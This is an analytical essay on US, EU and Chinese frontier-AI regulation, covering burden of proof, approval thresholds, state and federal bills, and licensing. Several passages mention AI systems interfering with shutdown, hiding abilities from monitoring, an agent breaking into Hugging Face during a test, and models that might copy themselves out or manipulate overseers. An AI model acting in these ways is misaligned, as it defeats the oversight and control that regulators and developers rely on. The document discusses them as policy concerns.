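A system with a 0.8% chance of being dangerous barely passes under the original rule. Approving it immediately has an expected value of $1.9 billion, while testing it first and approving it if it passes has an expected value of $8.6 billion. With this test available, the regulator should approve a system immediately only if its chance of being dangerous is below about 0.06%. The threshold is much lower because holding the system back gives up only $500 million, while the test would prevent most of the possible loss.

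Testing can also help the developer. A system with a 5% chance of being dangerous would fail under the original rule, but if it passes the test, that chance falls to about 0.5% and the regulator can approve it. In this example, the regulator should refuse a system without testing it only if its chance of being dangerous is above about 9%. These results depend on the test being able to tell dangerous systems from safe ones. If it could not, waiting would waste $500 million.

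#### If the loss is unbounded

Some people think that human extinction would be infinitely bad, because it would also prevent the lives of all future generations. As L grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero. The regulator would have to refuse every system that had any chance of causing extinction, and would treat a chance of one in a trillion just like a chance of one in two. But if there were also a tiny chance that the system would prevent a pandemic from killing everyone, refusing it would carry an infinite expected loss too, and the regulator could not use the formula to choose between the two options.

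The regulator could avoid this by using a very large but finite loss. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of $80 quadrillion. With a benefit of $10 billion, the threshold would be about 1 in 8 million. Alternatively, the regulator could set a maximum p that no benefit can override, and weigh costs and benefits only for systems within that limit. This resembles the two tiers that the D.C. Circuit described for nuclear plants.

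### Who decides when the probability is disputed?

A numerical limit still depends on judgment, because someone has to decide what p is. Suppose the limit is 1% and three experts estimate the risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%. The system fails if the regulator uses the average, 1.9%, but passes if it uses the middle estimate, 0.5%. The regulator could give more weight to the expert it trusts most, but then people would argue about which expert to trust.

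Real disagreements can be much larger than this. After the *Challenger* disaster, Feynman also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Under a limit of 1 in 1,000, NASA's decision to launch would have depended on which group it believed. It eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were much closer. Few AI developers could settle such a dispute with their own test results, because it takes so many tests to support a claim about a rare event.

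Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span a very broad range instead of giving a clear line. They recommend thresholds with a margin of safety. For example, a regulator could require even the highest credible estimate to fall below 1%. The developer in the case of the three experts would then fail unless it persuaded the regulator that the 5% estimate was not credible. Limits on what a model can do don't require anyone to state a probability, but Raman and colleagues point out that they also imply a judgement about how much risk to tolerate.

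With a numerical standard, outsiders can at least see what the regulator decided and argue about the estimate, which is much harder with a vague one. The Supreme Court said in 1961 that it owed respect to the commission's interpretation of its own rules, partly because reactor technology was changing quickly. In 1988 another appeals court went further. The NRC had refused to take the action campaigners wanted against Boston Edison, a power company, and the court held that it could not review the refusal because the law lacked "a meaningful standard", according to a passage reproduced by Syfert, a database of court citations.

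Frontier AI is also changing quickly, which is a good reason to give its regulator similar freedom. But under a phrase like "adequate protection", a strict regulator could block almost any model and a lenient one could approve nearly all of them, without any change in the law. Legislators who don't want to fix a probability could still limit this discretion, for example by naming the harms that matter and requiring the regulator to publish its tests and explain which experts it believed.

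## What do AI laws and bills require developers to show?

No American or European law in force requires a developer to convince a regulator that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. US state laws mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and test results. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to affirmative safety. Companies that sign it promise to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable, but they judge that themselves. Several federal proposals from 2026 would let the US government stop a dangerous model, but most would place the burden of proof on the government.

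### How SB 1047 changed before the veto

California considered a stricter rule in SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. An early version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to others expected to perform about as well. To make the determination, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that could kill large numbers of people. The developer also had to leave a safety margin and allow for changes people might make to the model after training.

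A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model, as long as it took precautions such as keeping the ability to shut it down. The determination therefore worked more like an exemption from the bill's other duties than a condition for training. The text as amended in April, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), called it a "limited duty exemption" and allowed developers to claim it, where the earlier text had required them to make the determination. The test stayed essentially the same.

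Developers without the exemption needed a safety plan that gave reasonable assurance against catastrophic harm. Critics, including some researchers at Caltech, objected that nobody could guarantee every possible use of a model was safe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* agrees that such a guarantee would be virtually impossible, but points out that the bill explicitly said reasonable assurance did not mean full certainty.

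Over the summer, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed dropping the exemption and adding outside audits. In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", so the standard now concerned the developer's conduct.

The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* still prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties. But no official would check the risk before release. A developer had up to 30 days after it began using or offering a model to send the state Attorney General its assessment of the possible harms, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

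Under either version, the Attorney General would have had to go to court to enforce the law, but would have had to prove different things. To defeat a positive safety determination, the state would only have had to show that the developer lacked good grounds for ruling out danger. To stop a release under the final text, it would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable. Inconclusive evidence would therefore have counted against a developer making a positive safety determination, but in the developer's favour under the final text.

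Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also thought it should have distinguished systems used in high-risk settings from those doing basic tasks. Neither objection is about who should bear the burden of proof. The objection about model size has some merit, because developers can get the same abilities from less computation each year. Distinguishing systems by their use is harder with a general-purpose model, which has no single defined use.

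### State laws that require disclosure

California tried again the next year with SB 53, a much lighter law also by Wiener. Since January 2026 it has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These companies must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

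Suppose a developer's model gave partial help with biological weapons in 12 of 200 tests, as in the example at the start. Under SB 53, the developer could publish a summary of these results and release the model the same day. It would break the law if it lied about the results, or if it had promised in its own framework to hold such a model back. SB 53 makes those promises enforceable, which improves on voluntary policies. But companies choose their own thresholds, so the law also gives them a reason to promise less.

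New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and in early 2026 they replaced most of the text, including this ban, with provisions modelled on SB 53. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a published framework, a report on each new model, and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours.

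Under the original ban, the state, not the developer, would still have had the burden of proving in court that the risk was unreasonable. But the state could have acted against a dangerous release before anyone was hurt, even if the developer had disclosed everything and fully followed its framework.

Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315, which adds outside audits from 2028. John Curran, the state Senate's Republican leader, complained during the chamber's consideration of the bill in May 2026 that nothing in the draft would stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor, according to Shaw Local, an Illinois news outlet. Legislators then specified who could conduct an audit and what it should cover, and the Senate passed the bill 52–5.

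The audits are meant to check compliance, so a company could do well by faithfully following a weak framework. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, welcomed SB 315 in a statement to Capitol News Illinois. But he warned that such modest requirements might get locked in as the long-term norm.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses. The developer must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025.

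One provision does put the burden of proof on the developer. A company whose model passes the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to substantiate this. If the European Commission isn't persuaded, it can reject the argument. The model then stays in the stricter category, but the company can still sell it.

Most developers show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety chapter requires a company to define in advance how much of each systemic risk it would accept, with a safety margin, and then check its model against these limits. The company may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise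 it has to reduce them or hold the model back.

Under the code, the developer with 12 disputed answers would have to conclude that the risk was acceptable before going ahead. A lack of proof that its model was dangerous would not be enough. But the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether its model meets them. It normally sends a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, and it does not have to wait for approval.

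A company that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it can demand new safeguards against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has given rise to a "serious and substantiated concern". Much of the burden of proof therefore falls on the Commission once a model is on sale. The Commission can fine a company for withholding evidence, but the model is not automatically taken off the market.

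### Federal bills that let the government stop a model

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan) lists published frameworks and outside audits among the draft's requirements, but it lists no power to stop a model. In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and added that power.

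Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The casualty and damage thresholds for such a risk are close to those in SB 53. In urgent cases the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The order would take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

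At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, so the burden of proof is on the government, though it might not be heavy. The Secretary would also make the final decision, which a court could overturn only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A cautious Secretary could probably keep the model with 12 disputed answers off the market for a while, but the model would stay on sale if the Secretary was unsure and did nothing.

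The FRONTIER Act comes closer to affirmative safety in its rules for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the company was reducing catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This test resembles the approval formula in the previous section and gives companies the same incentive to exaggerate the benefits.

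A bad report would not stop a release, however. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the verifier would then give an opinion on the plan. The verifier would have to refer the matter to the Secretary for a possible emergency order only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets fines for failing to hire a verifier or respond to its report, but none specifically for failing to make a recommended correction.

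The bill also requires large developers to file a statement and pay a fee before they build or run a frontier model. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form.

Without any such law, the Commerce Department temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models in June by issuing export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders.

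Another bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the government act only after something had gone wrong. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include cases where nobody is hurt, such as a system interfering with a shutdown or hiding its abilities from monitoring.

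Once the Secretary had issued an order, the system would stay off by default. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force, and if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit.

The bill excludes incidents during structured tests, which may be a serious gap. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover such a breach, because it began during an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

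Anthropic has written a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. It would require more of the government than the FRONTIER Act does. According to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

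A company spokesperson told Bloomberg, in *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, that the proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". The government could do so only if it had fairly clear evidence. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading companies have disclosed has caused harm on this scale. The government would not have to wait for such harm, since the test concerns future risk, but a judge may be reluctant to stop a valuable product to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened.

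In Senate negotiations, Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed putting some of the burden on developers through a "duty of care" to prevent catastrophic harm. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary might have been able to request proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. That proof would have concerned the company's precautions more than the safety of its model.

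The bill would also have let the government block some unsafe models and let companies challenge its decision in court, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators had published no text, so it is impossible to say whether the government or the company would have lost if the evidence was inconclusive.

### Which texts shift the burden?

The early version of SB 1047 and the EU's code treat doubt about a model's safety as a reason for caution, which shifts part of the burden of proof to developers. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require disclosure, and SB 315 adds audits. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft also require disclosure or reports, but under them the government has to justify stopping a model.

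| Text | Who must show what | To whom | Standard | If nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early version | Developer: the model has no hazardous capability | State | Reasonably exclude the possibility | Training can go ahead with more precautions |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Developer: its precautions. State: unreasonable risk, to stop a release | Attorney General; a court | Reasonable care; unreasonable risk | Release can go ahead, but the state may sue |
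| SB 53 (in force) | Developer: its framework and risk assessments | The public and the state | No required level of safety | Fines, but no automatic bar on release |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Developer: its safety plan. State: unreasonable risk, to stop a release | The state; a court | Unreasonable risk | Release can go ahead, but the state may sue |
| RAISE Act, as amended (from 2027) | Developer: its framework and risk assessments | The public and the state | No required level of safety | Fines, but no automatic bar on release |
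| SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer: its framework, and compliance with it | The public, the state and an auditor | Mainly the developer's own framework | No automatic bar on release |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer: risks are acceptable | Itself, with a report to the AI Office | Its own criteria, with a safety margin | Companies that signed the code must hold the model back |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Secretary: imminent catastrophic risk | A hearing in the department, then a court | Adequate evidence | The model can stay in use |
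| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security Secretary: an incident has occurred | The department, then a court | Not stated | The model can stay in use |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department: near-term catastrophic risk | A federal judge | Foreseeable risk above set thresholds | The model can stay in use |
| Senate talks | Developer, on request: reasonable steps | Commerce Secretary | Duty of care | Undecided |

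### Federal override and the 2026 elections

A federal law could also stop states from adopting stricter rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The July bill would override state laws with no time limit, but only on disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets.

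Besides those three laws, the FRONTIER Act would also override state requirements that a developer obtain certification or "other approval" as a condition of releasing a model. States would therefore probably be unable to introduce affirmative safety, even though the bill creates no federal approval process to replace it.

This may change, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. On 19 November Trahan's office published an outline of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not yet released the text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

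None of the federal proposals had become law by the end of November. In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu's bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, but House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted a vote before the new Congress began in January. The Senate talks had stalled before the election, and Cruz said any committee action would have to wait until after it (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

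The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain. President Trump could veto their bills, and his administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will be in the new House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, pausing advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public from its risks.

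## How would licensing of frontier AI work?

A licensing requirement makes an activity unlawful until an official permits it. For frontier AI, a government could license the company, the model, the training run or the data centre. These licences would control different things, so a government might want more than one.

A company licence would work much like a bank's. The regulator checks that the applicant has secure computers, competent staff and managers who act on safety warnings, and it can withdraw the licence if the company stops meeting these conditions. This licence can cover what a company does with a model internally as well as what it sells. But the regulator would learn little about any particular model from these checks. Withdrawing the licence could shut down every product the company offers, including the safe ones, so a regulator might hesitate to withdraw it over one bad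 model.

A model licence is closer to drug approval, because the regulator examines a finished system and can rely on test results instead of forecasts. But unless the law also covers internal use, the company can run the model for months before applying, and someone could steal it in that time. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, the regulator cannot recall the copies.

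A licence for a training run resembles a nuclear construction permit. It can stop a dangerous model from being built, but the regulator has to judge the model before anyone can test it, using the company's plans and the behaviour of earlier models. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without another large training run, by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

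One advantage of licensing data centres is that large ones are hard to hide, since the largest use as much electricity as a city. The licence could forbid the owner from hosting any training run that lacks its own permit. But the same chips can train a model, run it for customers or do scientific work, so a well-run data centre is no evidence that a model trained there is safe. A developer could also avoid the licence by renting computing power abroad or spreading training across several smaller sites.

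None of these licences gives the regulator much control over what customers build with an approved model. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September 2026, would partly address this through guidelines. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), these would help organisations track AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision) and verify who built them.

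### Early proposals

Licensing drew wide attention in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred to regulate risky uses of AI. Some critics suspected that Altman wanted to keep out smaller rivals. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

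Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and Republican, published a one-page framework in September 2023. It proposed that an independent body license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, overseeing data and reporting incidents. The framework did not specify how safe a model had to be, so a company with a thorough testing programme could have met these conditions even if its model was dangerous.

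Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), were more cautious about licences. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, require developers to register and report on their models, and find some way to enforce the standards. Licensing was one option, and could apply to release or to development. They thought it suitable only for the most dangerous activities, where weaker measures seemed inadequate, and warned that it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

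### Three bills in Congress

In December 2024, a bipartisan group of U.S. senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The sponsors hoped it would start a discussion, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office. The bill lapsed a few weeks later when that Congress ended.

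Romney's bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models before release. The office could have blocked a release because of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. It could not have required developers to test for other risks as part of its evaluation, so it might have missed a model that resisted being shut down.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried a different approach in September 2025. Their bill (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025) would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over whatever the department needed for the tests, possibly including a model's code, training data and weights. Releasing a model without taking part would be illegal.

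The department's testers would attack the model's safeguards with about as much skill as a sophisticated criminal, then report the risks to the company. But the bill sets no pass mark, so companies would have to produce evidence without having to persuade anyone that their models are safe. A company could learn from this report that its model helps people make biological weapons and still release it without breaking this law.

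It also sets no deadline for the tests. If handing over a model counted as taking part, a company could release the model the same day. If the company had to wait for the tests to finish, a backlog could keep the model off the market indefinitely, even though nobody had found it dangerous.

The programme is mainly meant to help Congress decide what to do next. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options, which could include nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

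Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set up its rules and review process. Companies would then need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and the models would need approval before release, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that companies would also have to give the department complete access to their data centres and other infrastructure.

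The pause puts a heavier burden on developers than an ordinary licence does. If Congress failed to fund the department, or a president failed to appoint anyone to run it, companies would have nowhere to apply and the pause would continue. This gives even opponents of regulation a reason to get the department working, but it could also delay a harmless model for years.

The department could never approve superintelligence, so the definition of that word determines which models it could license. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some models already on sale might have met that description. Their press release introducing the bill covered AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation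 to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also banned any system capable of disempowering humanity.

The table compares the three bills.

| | Romney's bill (2024) | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (2025) | Sanders and Casar's bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if it is general-purpose or designed for certain dangerous fields | Developing or releasing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developing, distributing or releasing "advanced" AI |
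| Who decides | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety | The Energy Department tests, but nobody approves the release | Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Evidence | The developer's results on an evaluation designed by the government | Whatever the Energy Department requests for its tests | Access to the company's infrastructure, and a model review |
| Time limit | 90 days | None | None in the sponsors' summary |
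| If officials do nothing | Release can go ahead | Unclear, because the bill does not define taking part | Release stays illegal |
| Appeal | Second review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce | None | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Penalty | Up to 10 years in prison; fines of up to $1 million a day | Fines of at least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of authorisation and assets |

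The bills also differ in who can change the trigger, which matters because a fixed computing threshold soon goes out of date. Under Romney's bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have recommended changes to Congress at least every two years. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Secretary of Energy could write a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution. Wilkins reports that Sanders and Casar would leave the definition of "advanced" entirely to the head of the new department. Only this last arrangement is likely to keep up with the technology, but it would let one official decide which companies need permission to operate.

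The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it. Its prospects have improved since Democrats won both houses, but Wilkins was unsure whether moderate Democrats would back it. Any bill not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

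### One application under Romney's bill

Romney's bill describes its review process in the most detail. Suppose it had become law, and the developer whose model gave 12 disputed answers about biological weapons now wants to release that model.

The company did not need permission to train the model, but during training it had to follow federal cybersecurity standards and standards for red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour). If the data centre could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, its owner had to report its ownership and location to the office. At full speed, a site with that capacity would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. A site a tenth as powerful would take about four months, but its owner would not have to report it, so the company could have trained the model there without the office knowing about the site.

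Next, the company runs the government's evaluation, which compares the risk from the model with a baseline of how well a person could create the same threat without a frontier model. The baseline at least gives the biologists a clear question to argue about. If all 12 answers are textbook material, they add little to what a novice could already do, but if two of the answers would save a novice months of work, the model increases the risk.

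On 1 March the company sends its results to the office, which accepts the notice a week later. The Under Secretary does not have to review every model, but the two answers worry her enough to begin a review. She has 90 days to finish it. She asks how the model behaves after someone retrains it to stop refusing. The company must provide any material she considers necessary, but the bill does not make clear whether she can order a test the company has never run.

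By early June she has to judge whether the company has done enough to reduce the risk. She can prohibit the release if she finds "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. A cautious official could apply those words to any serious doubt the company has not resolved, which would put the burden of proof on the company. A more permissive official could require evidence that the two answers help a novice before prohibiting the release. The bill allows either reading, so the result may depend on who holds the job.

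If the Under Secretary cannot decide, the company can release the model, because the bill forbids only the release of models she has prohibited. In that respect, the bill creates a veto rather than a licensing requirement. It doesn't expressly require the company to wait while she reviews the model, although the Secretary of Commerce could set timelines by regulation.

Suppose she prohibits the release on 5 June. She has to explain why and can add technical advice. The company strengthens its filters, runs the missing retraining test and asks for a second review, which gets priority but can take another 90 days. If the model passes, the company can release it in early September, about six months after applying. The company could also ask the Secretary of Commerce to overturn her decision, which would take up to 90 days. The bill does not mention court appeals, but companies can usually challenge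 a federal agency's decision in court under other laws.

If the company knowingly releases the model despite the ban, the people responsible could spend up to ten years in prison. That threat is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine of up to $1 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

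The bill has other gaps. The company could use the model internally throughout the review, since "deploy" means giving access to outsiders. If the model turned out to be dangerous after release, the office would have no express power to withdraw it. The U.S. Senate text also defines a covered model as one that "is accessible to users in the United States", even though the review is meant for models that are not yet public. A court would probably try to reconcile the two, but a company could argue that its unreleased model was not covered.

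### Government access without a licence

The US government can also examine models before release without deciding whether to approve them. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before releasing them, according to ExecutiveGov. ArcaMax describes it as voluntary reviews by federal agencies. Officials may find a problem that the company missed, especially if they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

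According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The summary lists no power to block the release. Three weeks might be enough to run existing tests, but it is hardly enough to investigate a surprising result and repair the model. Sharing the weights would also create another copy that spies could steal.

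A company that refused would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. At the minimum rate, a year of fines would total $36.5 million, which a large developer could easily afford.

Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators considered letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. This would have made the government less dependent on developers' own results, but the talks later stalled.

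### China's filing system

China already has a permission system, although it calls the process "filing". Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. Baidu, for example, opened its Ernie chatbot to the public that August only after getting approval.

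The company first tests its own service and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Officials can test the service themselves before passing the file to the national office. The rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally or for research, so they control public services and not training.

By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed China's review process, and the number has grown since. A regulator can therefore handle hundreds of applications without bringing an AI industry to a halt. But China's reviewers have a much easier question to answer than whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

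A technical document from February 2024, which a similar national standard has since replaced, lists 31 risks for companies to test. They include content that threatens the state or violates "core socialist values", discrimination, theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A service has to answer at least 90% of a sample of test questions acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer.

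These are clear pass marks, which none of the American bills provides, but they would be far too lenient for biological weapons. A model that refused 190 of 200 dangerous questions would pass at 95%, even if the other ten answers explained how to start a pandemic. The 2024 document advises companies to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these dangers.

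## When should permission be required, and can it be given in stages?

Requiring permission early can prevent more harm than requiring it late, but it leaves the regulator with less evidence to judge. A law could require permission at any of seven points.

| Gate | Evidence available by then | Harm that may already have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The company's plans and security, and results from earlier models | None from this model |
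| Checkpoints during training | Tests of unfinished versions, and records of their behaviour | Theft of an unfinished version, or its escape from the training environment |
| Before internal use | Tests of the finished model | Theft, escape, or damage during the tests |
| Before limited release | Records of staff use, and what monitoring caught | Misuse by staff, or damage to the company's own systems |
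| Before general release | Experience with selected customers | Harm by those customers, or to them |
| Before publication of weights | Experience with the public, and tests in which experts retrain the model | Harm from public use, although the company can still switch the model off |
| After a major change | The old version's record, and tests of the new one | Damage during testing, or during use if nobody recognised the change as major |

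Some companies publish a model's weights on the day they release it, so they have no evidence from public use to offer.

Developers already test at several of these points. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR (formerly ARC Evals, the testing group in Akash's post), company policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards. But a test only works as a gate if the company has to stop until the results are good enough.

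A major change is harder to define than the other gates. Retraining a model clearly could count, but so could giving it new instructions. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often one of its models tried to break into computer infrastructure during a test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Removing those would therefore be a major change, even though the model would stay the same.

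### Should a developer need permission to train?

The main argument for requiring permission before training is that a model can do harm without being released. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that a company may discover only in its own tests that its model is dangerous. The company would probably not release it, but someone could still steal it. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model spread beyond their intended users in 2023. No catastrophe followed, but LLaMA was weak by today's standards.

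A model might also cause harm by itself. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns that a powerful enough model could copy itself out of the company's computers or manipulate its overseers before training finishes. She imagines a project run by the US government, with a board that must approve the training of new models and a safety case at each checkpoint.

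The main argument against requiring permission before training is that the regulator would have to forecast what the model will be able to do. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that new capabilities can surprise even a model's developers. If developers have to prove in advance that the finished model will be safe, this uncertainty could block almost every large training run, including harmless ones.

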